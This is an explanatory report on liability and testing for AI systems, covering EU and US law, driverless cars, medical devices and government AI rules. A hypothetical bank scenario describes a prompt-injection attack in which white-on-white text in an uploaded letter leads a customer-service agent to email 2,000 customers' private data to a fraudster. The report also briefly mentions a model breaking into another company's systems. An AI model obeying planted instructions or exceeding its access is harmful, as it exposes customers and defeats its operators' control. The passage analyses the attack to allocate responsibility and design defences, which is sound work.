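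The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It does not cover discrimination or a data leak as such, so an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects would have to claim under another law.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose claims fall outside product liability law now depend on other EU laws, such as data protection law, and on the national laws of the 27 member states.

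### Recent US cases

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so claims mostly depend on state law. In a negligence case, the victim must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. In a product liability case, the victim must show that the product was defective, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

This question arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit filed after the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the company's chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or who was responsible for what.

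In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a rejected job applicant to sue the vendor of a screening tool for discrimination, reasoning that the vendor might have acted as the employers' agent. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a Florida jury assigned Tesla 33% of the blame for a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system, and the driver 67%. These cases suggest that a supplier can be held liable even when its customer or user made the final decision. The Workday ruling came before any trial, however, so it is weak evidence of who will win such cases.

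Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Law at the Speed of AI* mentions a case to watch, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, which tests how well laws written for human conduct deal with breaches by a company's models and agents.

### Is a pass a defence?

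In an American court, passing a test or following a standard is usually evidence of care but not a complete defence. Industry custom was likewise not a complete defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. Some medical devices are an exception, because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the strictest form of federal pre-market approval blocks many state-law claims. No American agency gives AI models this kind of approval.

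EU product liability law has no general defence for following a standard either. A manufacturer is not liable if a legal requirement itself caused the defect, but a voluntary standard will seldom qualify. The AI Act's presumption of conformity applies between a company and its regulator, and does not stop a victim from proving a defect.

A test report can also hurt the company that wrote it. If a vendor recorded three successful attacks in 300 attempts and launched without a fix, a victim's lawyer will use the report to show that the vendor knew. This may tempt companies to test less or write less down, but that would be a poor strategy. A lawyer can argue that a company was careless to skip an obvious test, and EU courts can presume a defect when evidence is missing. A company is safest if it records both the failure and its reason for launching anyway.

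### The bank and the hidden instruction

Suppose an EU bank buys a customer-service agent that a vendor built on another company's model. The agent can read uploaded documents, look up accounts and send emails. A fraudster uploads a letter that includes, in white text on a white background, instructions to collect other customers' details and email them to him. The agent sends him the names, addresses and balances of 2,000 people.

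Each part may have worked as advertised. The model follows instructions well, the database returns data to authorised programs, and the email tool sends emails. But the system combined access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three would have stopped this theft.

The data supplier probably had no part in the leak, nobody had adapted the model, and the 2,000 customers could not have prevented it, which leaves three companies that could be responsible.

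| Company | Test before launch | Evidence to keep | Contract terms | Liability for the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Attack the model with hidden instructions, and report results for one try and for many | Results for the exact version supplied | Disclose known weaknesses, and give notice before changing the model | Mainly to the vendor under their contract; to customers only if it handled their data and broke its own data protection duties |
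| Vendor | Let skilled attackers try the complete agent with its tools connected | Failed and successful attacks, the list of permissions, logs | Fix serious faults by a deadline, and allow the bank to audit | To the bank under contract; to customers if it broke its own data protection duties |
| Bank | Check whether one customer's chat can open another's records | Access settings and the signed decision to launch | Restrict the agent's access, and report incidents to the vendor | To customers, unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way |

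The bank's test is the simplest and most useful here. Published results on prompt injection suggest that the developer cannot promise that its model will ignore every hidden instruction. But the bank can limit database access to the account of the customer who has logged in, whatever requests the model sends. The vendor should have designed the agent to work within that limit, and the bank should have checked it.

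The customers' best claim is under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which lets people claim for distress as well as financial loss. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must prove its security was appropriate, and that a criminal's involvement does not automatically excuse it. Fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage. The AI Act gives the customers little help, because answering questions about accounts is not on its high-risk list, and the new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the leak itself.

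If the customers win €2 million in total, they can collect it all from the bank. Suppose the vendor's contract limits its liability to the bank to €300,000, and the developer's standard terms limit its liability to the vendor to €50,000. If the courts enforce both limits, the bank ends up paying €1.7 million, the vendor €250,000 and the developer €50,000, even if the developer was half to blame because its model was weak. Banks can bargain over such limits, but a small vendor usually has to accept a large developer's terms.

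Since January 2025, a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required banks' contracts with technology suppliers to include security duties, help with incidents and, for important services, rights to inspect and audit. The bank remains fully responsible for its own compliance, even when a supplier causes the failure.

If the bank also stored customers' private documents, the hidden text could make the agent delete them instead of emailing account details. The customers could then also claim under the Product Liability Directive, because they would have lost private data, provided the agent went on the market after 9 December 2026. They could sue the vendor as the manufacturer without proving carelessness, and the developer if its model was defective and made the agent defective. The fraudster's crime would not reduce what either company owed.

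Contract limits do not bind the customers, so in this version they could demand the full €2 million from the developer, which would then have to recover what it could from the others. The developer would argue that the vendor had designed the agent badly by giving it the power to delete files, and a written warning against giving it that power would be valuable evidence.

Using the original agent for lending would change the duties before launch. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. If the bank gave the agent this new purpose, the bank would become the provider and, from December 2027, would need a conformity assessment. As a deployer, it would also have to keep the agent's logs with its other records under financial services law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*.

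### Where should the duty fall?

Economists traditionally put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, a rule the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In the first version of the bank example, that is the vendor or the bank, since limiting access to one account costs little and works even against attacks nobody has invented yet. The answer can change when many products share a fault. If 10,000 vendors would each spend €2,000 working around a weakness in one model, or €20 million in total, and the model's developer could fix it for €5 million, the developer should fix it.

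Courts would struggle to make this calculation after every accident, and companies need to know their duties beforehand. Making the model developer responsible for everything would be simpler. Developers have the most money and know the model best, and the proposed SAFE AI Act in the US would make them liable for some unintended actions by their models. But a developer cannot see that a bank has connected the model to every customer's account. If developers had to pay for such mistakes, they might ban banks and hospitals from using their models, or charge careful customers more to cover the errors of careless ones.

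*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues for shared duties. The regulated company that uses the system would keep the main responsibility, but regulators would also consider how developers and integrators contributed to the risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register of which company controls each layer of a system, so that a court could hold that company liable when the layer fails. A register would help victims find the right company, but it would not settle a case like the bank's, where the danger came from connecting several working layers.

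When companies share responsibility, each may assume that another has run the important test, an attitude Widder and Nafus found among engineers. The duties therefore have to be specific: the developer tests the model and warns of weaknesses, the vendor tests the assembled product, and the deployer tests it with its own records and permissions. Victims should still be able to claim full compensation from any liable company, because they are the least able to work out which test failed.

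*Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, proposes passing information through companies' existing contracts, because a provider may not be able to identify every supplier further up the chain. Confidential details would go to the contract partner and the most sensitive ones to regulators. Apple and Microsoft are among the members that supported this work, and large suppliers would benefit from dealing only with their direct customers. The plan is still more realistic than expecting a small vendor to negotiate with everyone in the chain.

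The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. The most useful term would require suppliers to give enough notice before changing a model for the new version to be tested, because neither the vendor nor the bank can retest for a change it doesn't know about.

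## How have testing rules worked for cars, medical devices and public services?

Regulators of cars and medical devices have decades of experience with testing, and both now have to deal with AI. Several governments have also written testing rules for the AI their own departments use. Cars have the best records of what happened after the tests, because crashes are hard to hide and can easily be counted.

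### Who approves a car

In Europe, a government authority approves each type of car before the maker can sell it. The authority, or a laboratory it appoints, checks the design and tests sample vehicles. In the United States, makers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, much as most providers of hiring tools will do under the EU's AI Act. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tests some cars after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order a recall.

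No federal standard specifies how well a car must drive itself, so some states require permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing cars without a driver and another for deploying them. The DMV can restrict or withdraw either permit.

Approval before sale can stop a bad design from reaching the road, but only if the authority has a test that reveals the fault. Such a test is fairly easy to design for brakes, because an engineer can specify the speed, the surface and the maximum stopping distance. It is harder for a driverless car, because nobody can list every situation the car will meet.

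### An argument instead of a pass mark

Car regulators have turned to the safety case. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The maker starts with a broad claim, breaks it into smaller ones and supports each with evidence.

A robotaxi company's case for driving on freeways might include these claims:

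- The car recognises a closed lane from cones, signs or parked police vehicles. The evidence is a set of recorded and simulated closures.
- If it enters a closed lane by mistake, it stops or leaves without endangering workers. The evidence comes from a test track.
- Mistaken entries are rarer than a stated limit. The evidence comes from supervised driving before launch and from the whole fleet afterwards.

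The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It lists hazards and common reasoning errors that a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. It also requires "safety performance indicators", measurements that show whether the case still holds once the cars are in use. In the example, the company would count entries into closed lanes. If the count passed the limit, the third claim would be false and the company would have to reconsider its freeway service.

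ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI components inside a vehicle. Older car standards cover parts that break and functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the road. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both ideas to machine learning. Under it, the maker should trace safety requirements through training data selection, training and testing, and support the result with an assurance argument. UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle, so a company could use an ISO/PAS 8800 argument as part of its UL 4600 safety case.

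A company that already believes its product is safe may write a safety case, the argument that the product is safe, to match that belief. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. An assessor should therefore look for evidence against each claim, and the company should have to answer it.

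Safety cases are now part of global rules. A UN forum adopted the first worldwide regulations for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries regulate cars in two ways. One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is a technical regulation that countries such as the United States can write into their own law.

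The second text requires makers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary in the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs. They must also run a safety management system, write a safety case and monitor the vehicles after release. According to a UN meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the draft rules depend more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests. This leaves much to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case, and authorities in different countries may not be equally strict.

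The rules on approval are not yet in force, so nobody will know for some time whether they catch unsafe cars. A UN official told the news agency AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

### Driving 275 million miles

An obvious alternative to an argument is to drive the cars until their safety is clear. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, worked out how long this would take. Their report, *Driving to Safety*, used the American death rate for 2013 of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the number needed to show with confidence C that its rate is no worse is:

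n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

F is the death rate per mile, here 0.0000000109, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With the confidence level C at 95%, the distance n that the cars must drive without a death is about 275 million miles. The same zero-failure calculation applied to the bank's chatbot. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

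That assumes the fleet causes no deaths. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. By then the company would have replaced the software many times, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

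Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company needs far less driving to measure how often they occur. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety against fatal crashes by test driving alone, and that some uncertainty would remain even with better methods.

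### What Waymo's crash figures show

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is just short of RAND's figure, but the company can't use the simple formula because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo did not cause that crash, but the human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault.

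Waymo's record on injuries is strong. By the company's own analysis, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That amounts to about 841 crashes avoided. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but that figure rests on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers. The true average could plausibly be as high as eight, which would still be a reduction of about 86%.

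Any such comparison depends on the choice of human baseline. Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be smaller but still about 74%. The human figures also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober and attentive driver would be a higher standard, and Waymo uses a model of one when it assesses its software before release.

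An outside study reached a similar conclusion from older data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. It excluded incidents that a person would not normally report to the police, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

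The researchers could not do the same for Waymo's competitors because federal rules require driverless car companies to report crashes but not how many miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Ten crashes in a million miles and ten in a hundred million would look identical in the federal data. IIHS thinks the reporting system is too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

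### The freeway ban

In November 2026 California barred these same cars from its freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban took effect on 11 November and applied to both company permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, though the order did not require that.

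The ban is consistent with the crash figures. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't measure freeway safety. The construction-zone incidents were near misses with road workers that caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. The regulator was right to act without waiting for a worker to be killed.

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo has no permanent fix yet, so it is keeping its cars off freeways. The other recall, which followed a collision, concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic. Waymo finished updating the software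 for that problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

A recall of self-driving cars can mean a software update or a limit on where the cars go, rather than a trip to the garage. Two recalls in a day show that the company found, or had to admit, particular faults that its tests before release had not prevented, but they do not show that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers.

A recall also doesn't prove that the repair works. Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as CBS News reported, and the same kind of mistake happened again. NHTSA is now examining whether a 2025 software update stopped the cars from illegally passing school buses. Most of these violations happened after the company said it had installed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes,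 Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A repair needs its own test and pass mark, and the regulator should see both before closing the case.

According to its website, Waymo uses its safety case, not its crash statistics, to decide whether a software version is safe enough to release. It then uses crash data to check whether that process worked, which is a sensible division. On freeways, there were eleven incidents in about six weeks, and outsiders would learn a lot from seeing which claim in the safety case turned out to be wrong.

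### How the FDA clears an AI device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets most AI medical devices onto the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, with the same intended use. If the two use different technology, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective and raises no new kind of safety question. New types of device with low or moderate risk can go through a review called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

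Comparing a new device with an earlier one is quick, and it makes sense for small changes to a well-understood product. The FDA doesn't normally need a new trial to clear a slightly better thermometer. But these comparisons can form a long chain. A maker may compare its scan reader with a 2022 product that the FDA cleared by comparison with a 2019 one, and the first device in the chain may have had little clinical evidence behind it.

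Clinical validation means checking a device with data from real patients. In a retrospective study, researchers run the device on old records. In a prospective study, they collect results as new patients arrive. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign some patients or doctors to use the device and compare patient outcomes with and without it. Only a randomised trial can show fairly directly that a device improves care, because a tool can read scans accurately without changing what doctors do.

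In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published clinical validation data on 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2022. They found none for 226 of the devices, or 43%. Only 22 had a randomised trial. The 226 may still have been tested, since makers can give the FDA evidence that they never publish, but a hospital can't examine that evidence before it buys.

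*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, found that 60 (about 6%) of the 950 AI devices cleared by November 2024 had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The most common reasons were errors in diagnosis or measurement. The researchers linked missing clinical validation to more recalls, though this doesn't prove that a trial would have prevented them. Widely sold devices get more scrutiny, and a company that recalls a product promptly may be more careful than one that never does.

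The 43% is still a concern because if so many faults appear in the first year, a good number of them were probably present at clearance, and a test on real patients might have found some.

### The sepsis alarm that nobody had to clear

Epic's first sepsis model did not go through FDA clearance. US law exempts some software that only advises clinicians, and companies sold many prediction tools assuming they were exempt. The 2021 Michigan study that exposed the model's weakness therefore came from a customer with no duty to do it.

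In 2022 guidance, the FDA listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a medical device. In April 2024 it authorised its first AI sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from Prenosis, through the De Novo route.

FDA clearance might have stopped Epic's model, since a reviewer could have asked why the company dated the start of sepsis from the moment a doctor acted. But a reviewer who accepted that definition would have seen good scores, and a larger retrospective study using the same definition would have given the same misleading result. An independent team exposed the fault by using its own patients and its own definition of sepsis.

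### Changes agreed in advance

A device maker normally needs a new clearance for a significant change, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company can then make any change the plan covers without another submission.

The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things. The maker describes the planned changes, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. A plan for a sepsis alarm might read:

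| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model once a year on new records from adult patients |
| Test | Run the old and new versions on recent stays at five hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Pass mark | At the setting that catches 60% of cases, at least one alert in six is correct at every hospital, and the new version does no worse than the old one overall |
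| If it fails | Keep the old version and record the result |
| Outside the plan | Use in children, or a new definition of sepsis |

The maker must choose the pass mark before it has the new model, and someone outside the company must agree to that mark. Few other testing rules for AI require both. The EU's AI Act also exempts planned changes, but it usually leaves the assessment to the provider.

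A plan can't cover changes that nobody foresaw, and a loose plan would let a device drift far from the version that the FDA reviewed. If a plan allowed each yearly version to be one point less accurate than the last, the device could lose five points in five years without breaking the plan. The maker should therefore also compare every version with the original.

### Testing rules for governments' own AI

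Public agencies use AI to decide whom to investigate, who gets a benefit and which cases to handle first. People usually can't switch to another provider if the system is bad. The United States, Australia and the United Kingdom have each written testing rules for such systems.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the US rules in memo M-25-21 in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Australia's rules are part of a technical standard for government AI. The UK's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* comes from a group of government testers and describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard".

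| | United States | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests | Tests before use that reflect the expected real-world outcome, plus an impact assessment | Tests of correct function, human control, logging, faults and heavy use, among others | No fixed set; teams choose from nine modules according to the risk |
| Who tests | The agency, with a review by someone not involved in development | Testers with "a degree of independence" from the developers | The project team, with outside auditors for some high-risk systems |
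| Who signs | An agency official accepts the risk | The testing statements name nobody | A senior owner or governance board |
| Exceptions | A written waiver from the agency's chief AI officer | "Should" items are optional | Departments can adapt the framework |

Australia has the most specific list of testing rules. *Statement 26* requires agencies to keep formal test data separate from development data and to define what counts as a pass. It suggests repeating tests, setting minimum values and comparing the system with whatever did the job before. *Statement 27* requires tests of whether staff can control the system and whether its logs record who changed what, and when. Those logs would help an investigator after something went wrong.

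The UK framework is stronger on the decision to release. Testers recommend going ahead, going ahead with conditions, or fixing the system first. Someone then records the approval, for instance in minutes or on a signed form. If a safety or ethical problem remains, the people in charge must explicitly accept it. The framework also recommends measuring how long it takes to shut the system down completely, which few testing documents mention. However, the law does not require departments to follow any of this.

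The US memo deals with exceptions most openly. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer must give written reasons, track the waiver, report it to OMB and publish a summary. This is better than a rule with no exceptions, which agencies would quietly ignore. The memo also exempts small pilots that meet certain conditions. A pilot can still harm the people in it, so agencies should not let one run for years.

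A system could satisfy all three sets of rules and still have a fault in its purpose. Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to estimate people's fortnightly income by averaging their yearly earnings, and demanded money from anyone who seemed to have received too much in benefits. It unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people. The software was a simple calculation, not AI, and it probably did what its designers intended. It would have passed the kind of stress test that *Statement 28* requires, so the scheme needed review by a lawyer with the power to stop the launch.

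### Do agencies follow the rules?

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using the systems. Under an earlier memo with similar duties, the deadline was 1 December 2024, and OMB granted extensions for many systems. The main public record of compliance is the list of AI uses that each agency publishes every year. The agencies fill in these lists themselves, so an entry marked "tested" is only the agency's own claim and isn't evidence that the test was good.

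The UK has better evidence on a related rule, which since early 2024 has required central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly affects decisions about the public or interacts with them directly. The testing framework includes this record in its deployment checklist. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by January. Publishing a record is much easier than running a fairness test, so if departments were this slow with a compulsory record, they are unlikely to have adopted a voluntary testing framework quickly without someone checking.

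### Singapore's paired testers

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, set up by the government's media and technology regulator, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The products included tools for hospitals, banks and other businesses. The foundation published its findings in May 2025.

The testers spent much of their effort deciding what to test. General benchmarks rarely matched the product, and the deployers often had no suitable test data, so testers and deployers had to create some together with help from people who knew the work. Testing only the final answer was often not enough. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a refund, it may have retrieved the wrong document or misread the right one, and each fault needs a different fix. Many testers used another language model to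 grade the answers, which they found useful only with careful instructions and checks by people.

Singapore AISI draws on this experience in its advice to evaluators. A tool that writes up medical consultations, for example, needs tests with realistic summaries rather than multiple-choice questions. Some companies in regulated industries won't let test data leave their premises, so the tester has to work there. Someone evaluating a hiring tool needs to know discrimination law. These requirements make system testing slower and more expensive than running a benchmark.

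The pilot showed that outside testing of ordinary AI products is feasible, and it gave deployers a reason to explain what a good result would be. It did not show that tested products cause fewer harms, because the participants were volunteers, there was no comparison group, and the published lessons were mostly about methods. Each pair also chose its own tests, so nobody can rank the 17 products by their scores. Singapore AISI still lists making results comparable as an unsolved problem. The foundation has continued the work as a "sandbox" that other companies can join. Following some of the products tested there for a year would be an inexpensive way to find out whether the testing helped.

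### What carries over to general-purpose models

These methods depend on knowing what a product is for, so they transfer poorly to general-purpose AI models but well to many products built on them. The FDA clears a device for a stated use, and a robotaxi company can decide not to drive in snow. A general-purpose model has no such limit, since the same model can write a wedding speech and look for flaws in a bank's software, but products built on it often have one. A hospital that uses a model to write discharge letters can test that product almost as it would a medical device, with real patients' records and a named doctor who signs.

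Comparison with known failure rates works less well for AI. Waymo's result can be judged against human drivers, thousands of whom crash in the same cities every year. There is no such baseline for AI help with a biological weapon, and the acceptable number of failures after launch is close to zero. Having many users doesn't solve this, because the developer would have to release the model to get the data. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would pass 275 million in nine months, much faster than any fleet of cars could drive as many miles, and its developer would learn a great deal about common errors.

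Harm from a chatbot is also harder to notice than a crash. A driverless car's sensors record the impact, and somebody is usually on the scene. A person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never tell the developer, or may never know that the advice was bad. Developers can search their logs, but these record only the conversation, not what happened afterwards.

AI regulators could copy the reporting rules for cars while correcting their main fault. Developers would report near misses as well as injuries, and the number of uses as well as the number of incidents. California's frontier AI law currently requires neither. A regulator acted on eleven closed-lane incidents in which nobody was hurt, but in the same state a model's break-in at another company fell below the reporting threshold.

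The power to restrict a product without banning it is perhaps the most useful one for AI regulators to copy. Two days after three Waymo cars entered a construction zone, California barred the company from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets. The state could act quickly because Waymo needed a permit for particular kinds of driving, and one agency had the authority to change it. A regulator with similar powers over a hosted AI model could make the developer turn off the model's internet access, or limit its hacking abilities to approved users, while leaving its other features available to everyone. This would do much less damage than banning the model, so officials might be willing to act sooner and on weaker evidence.
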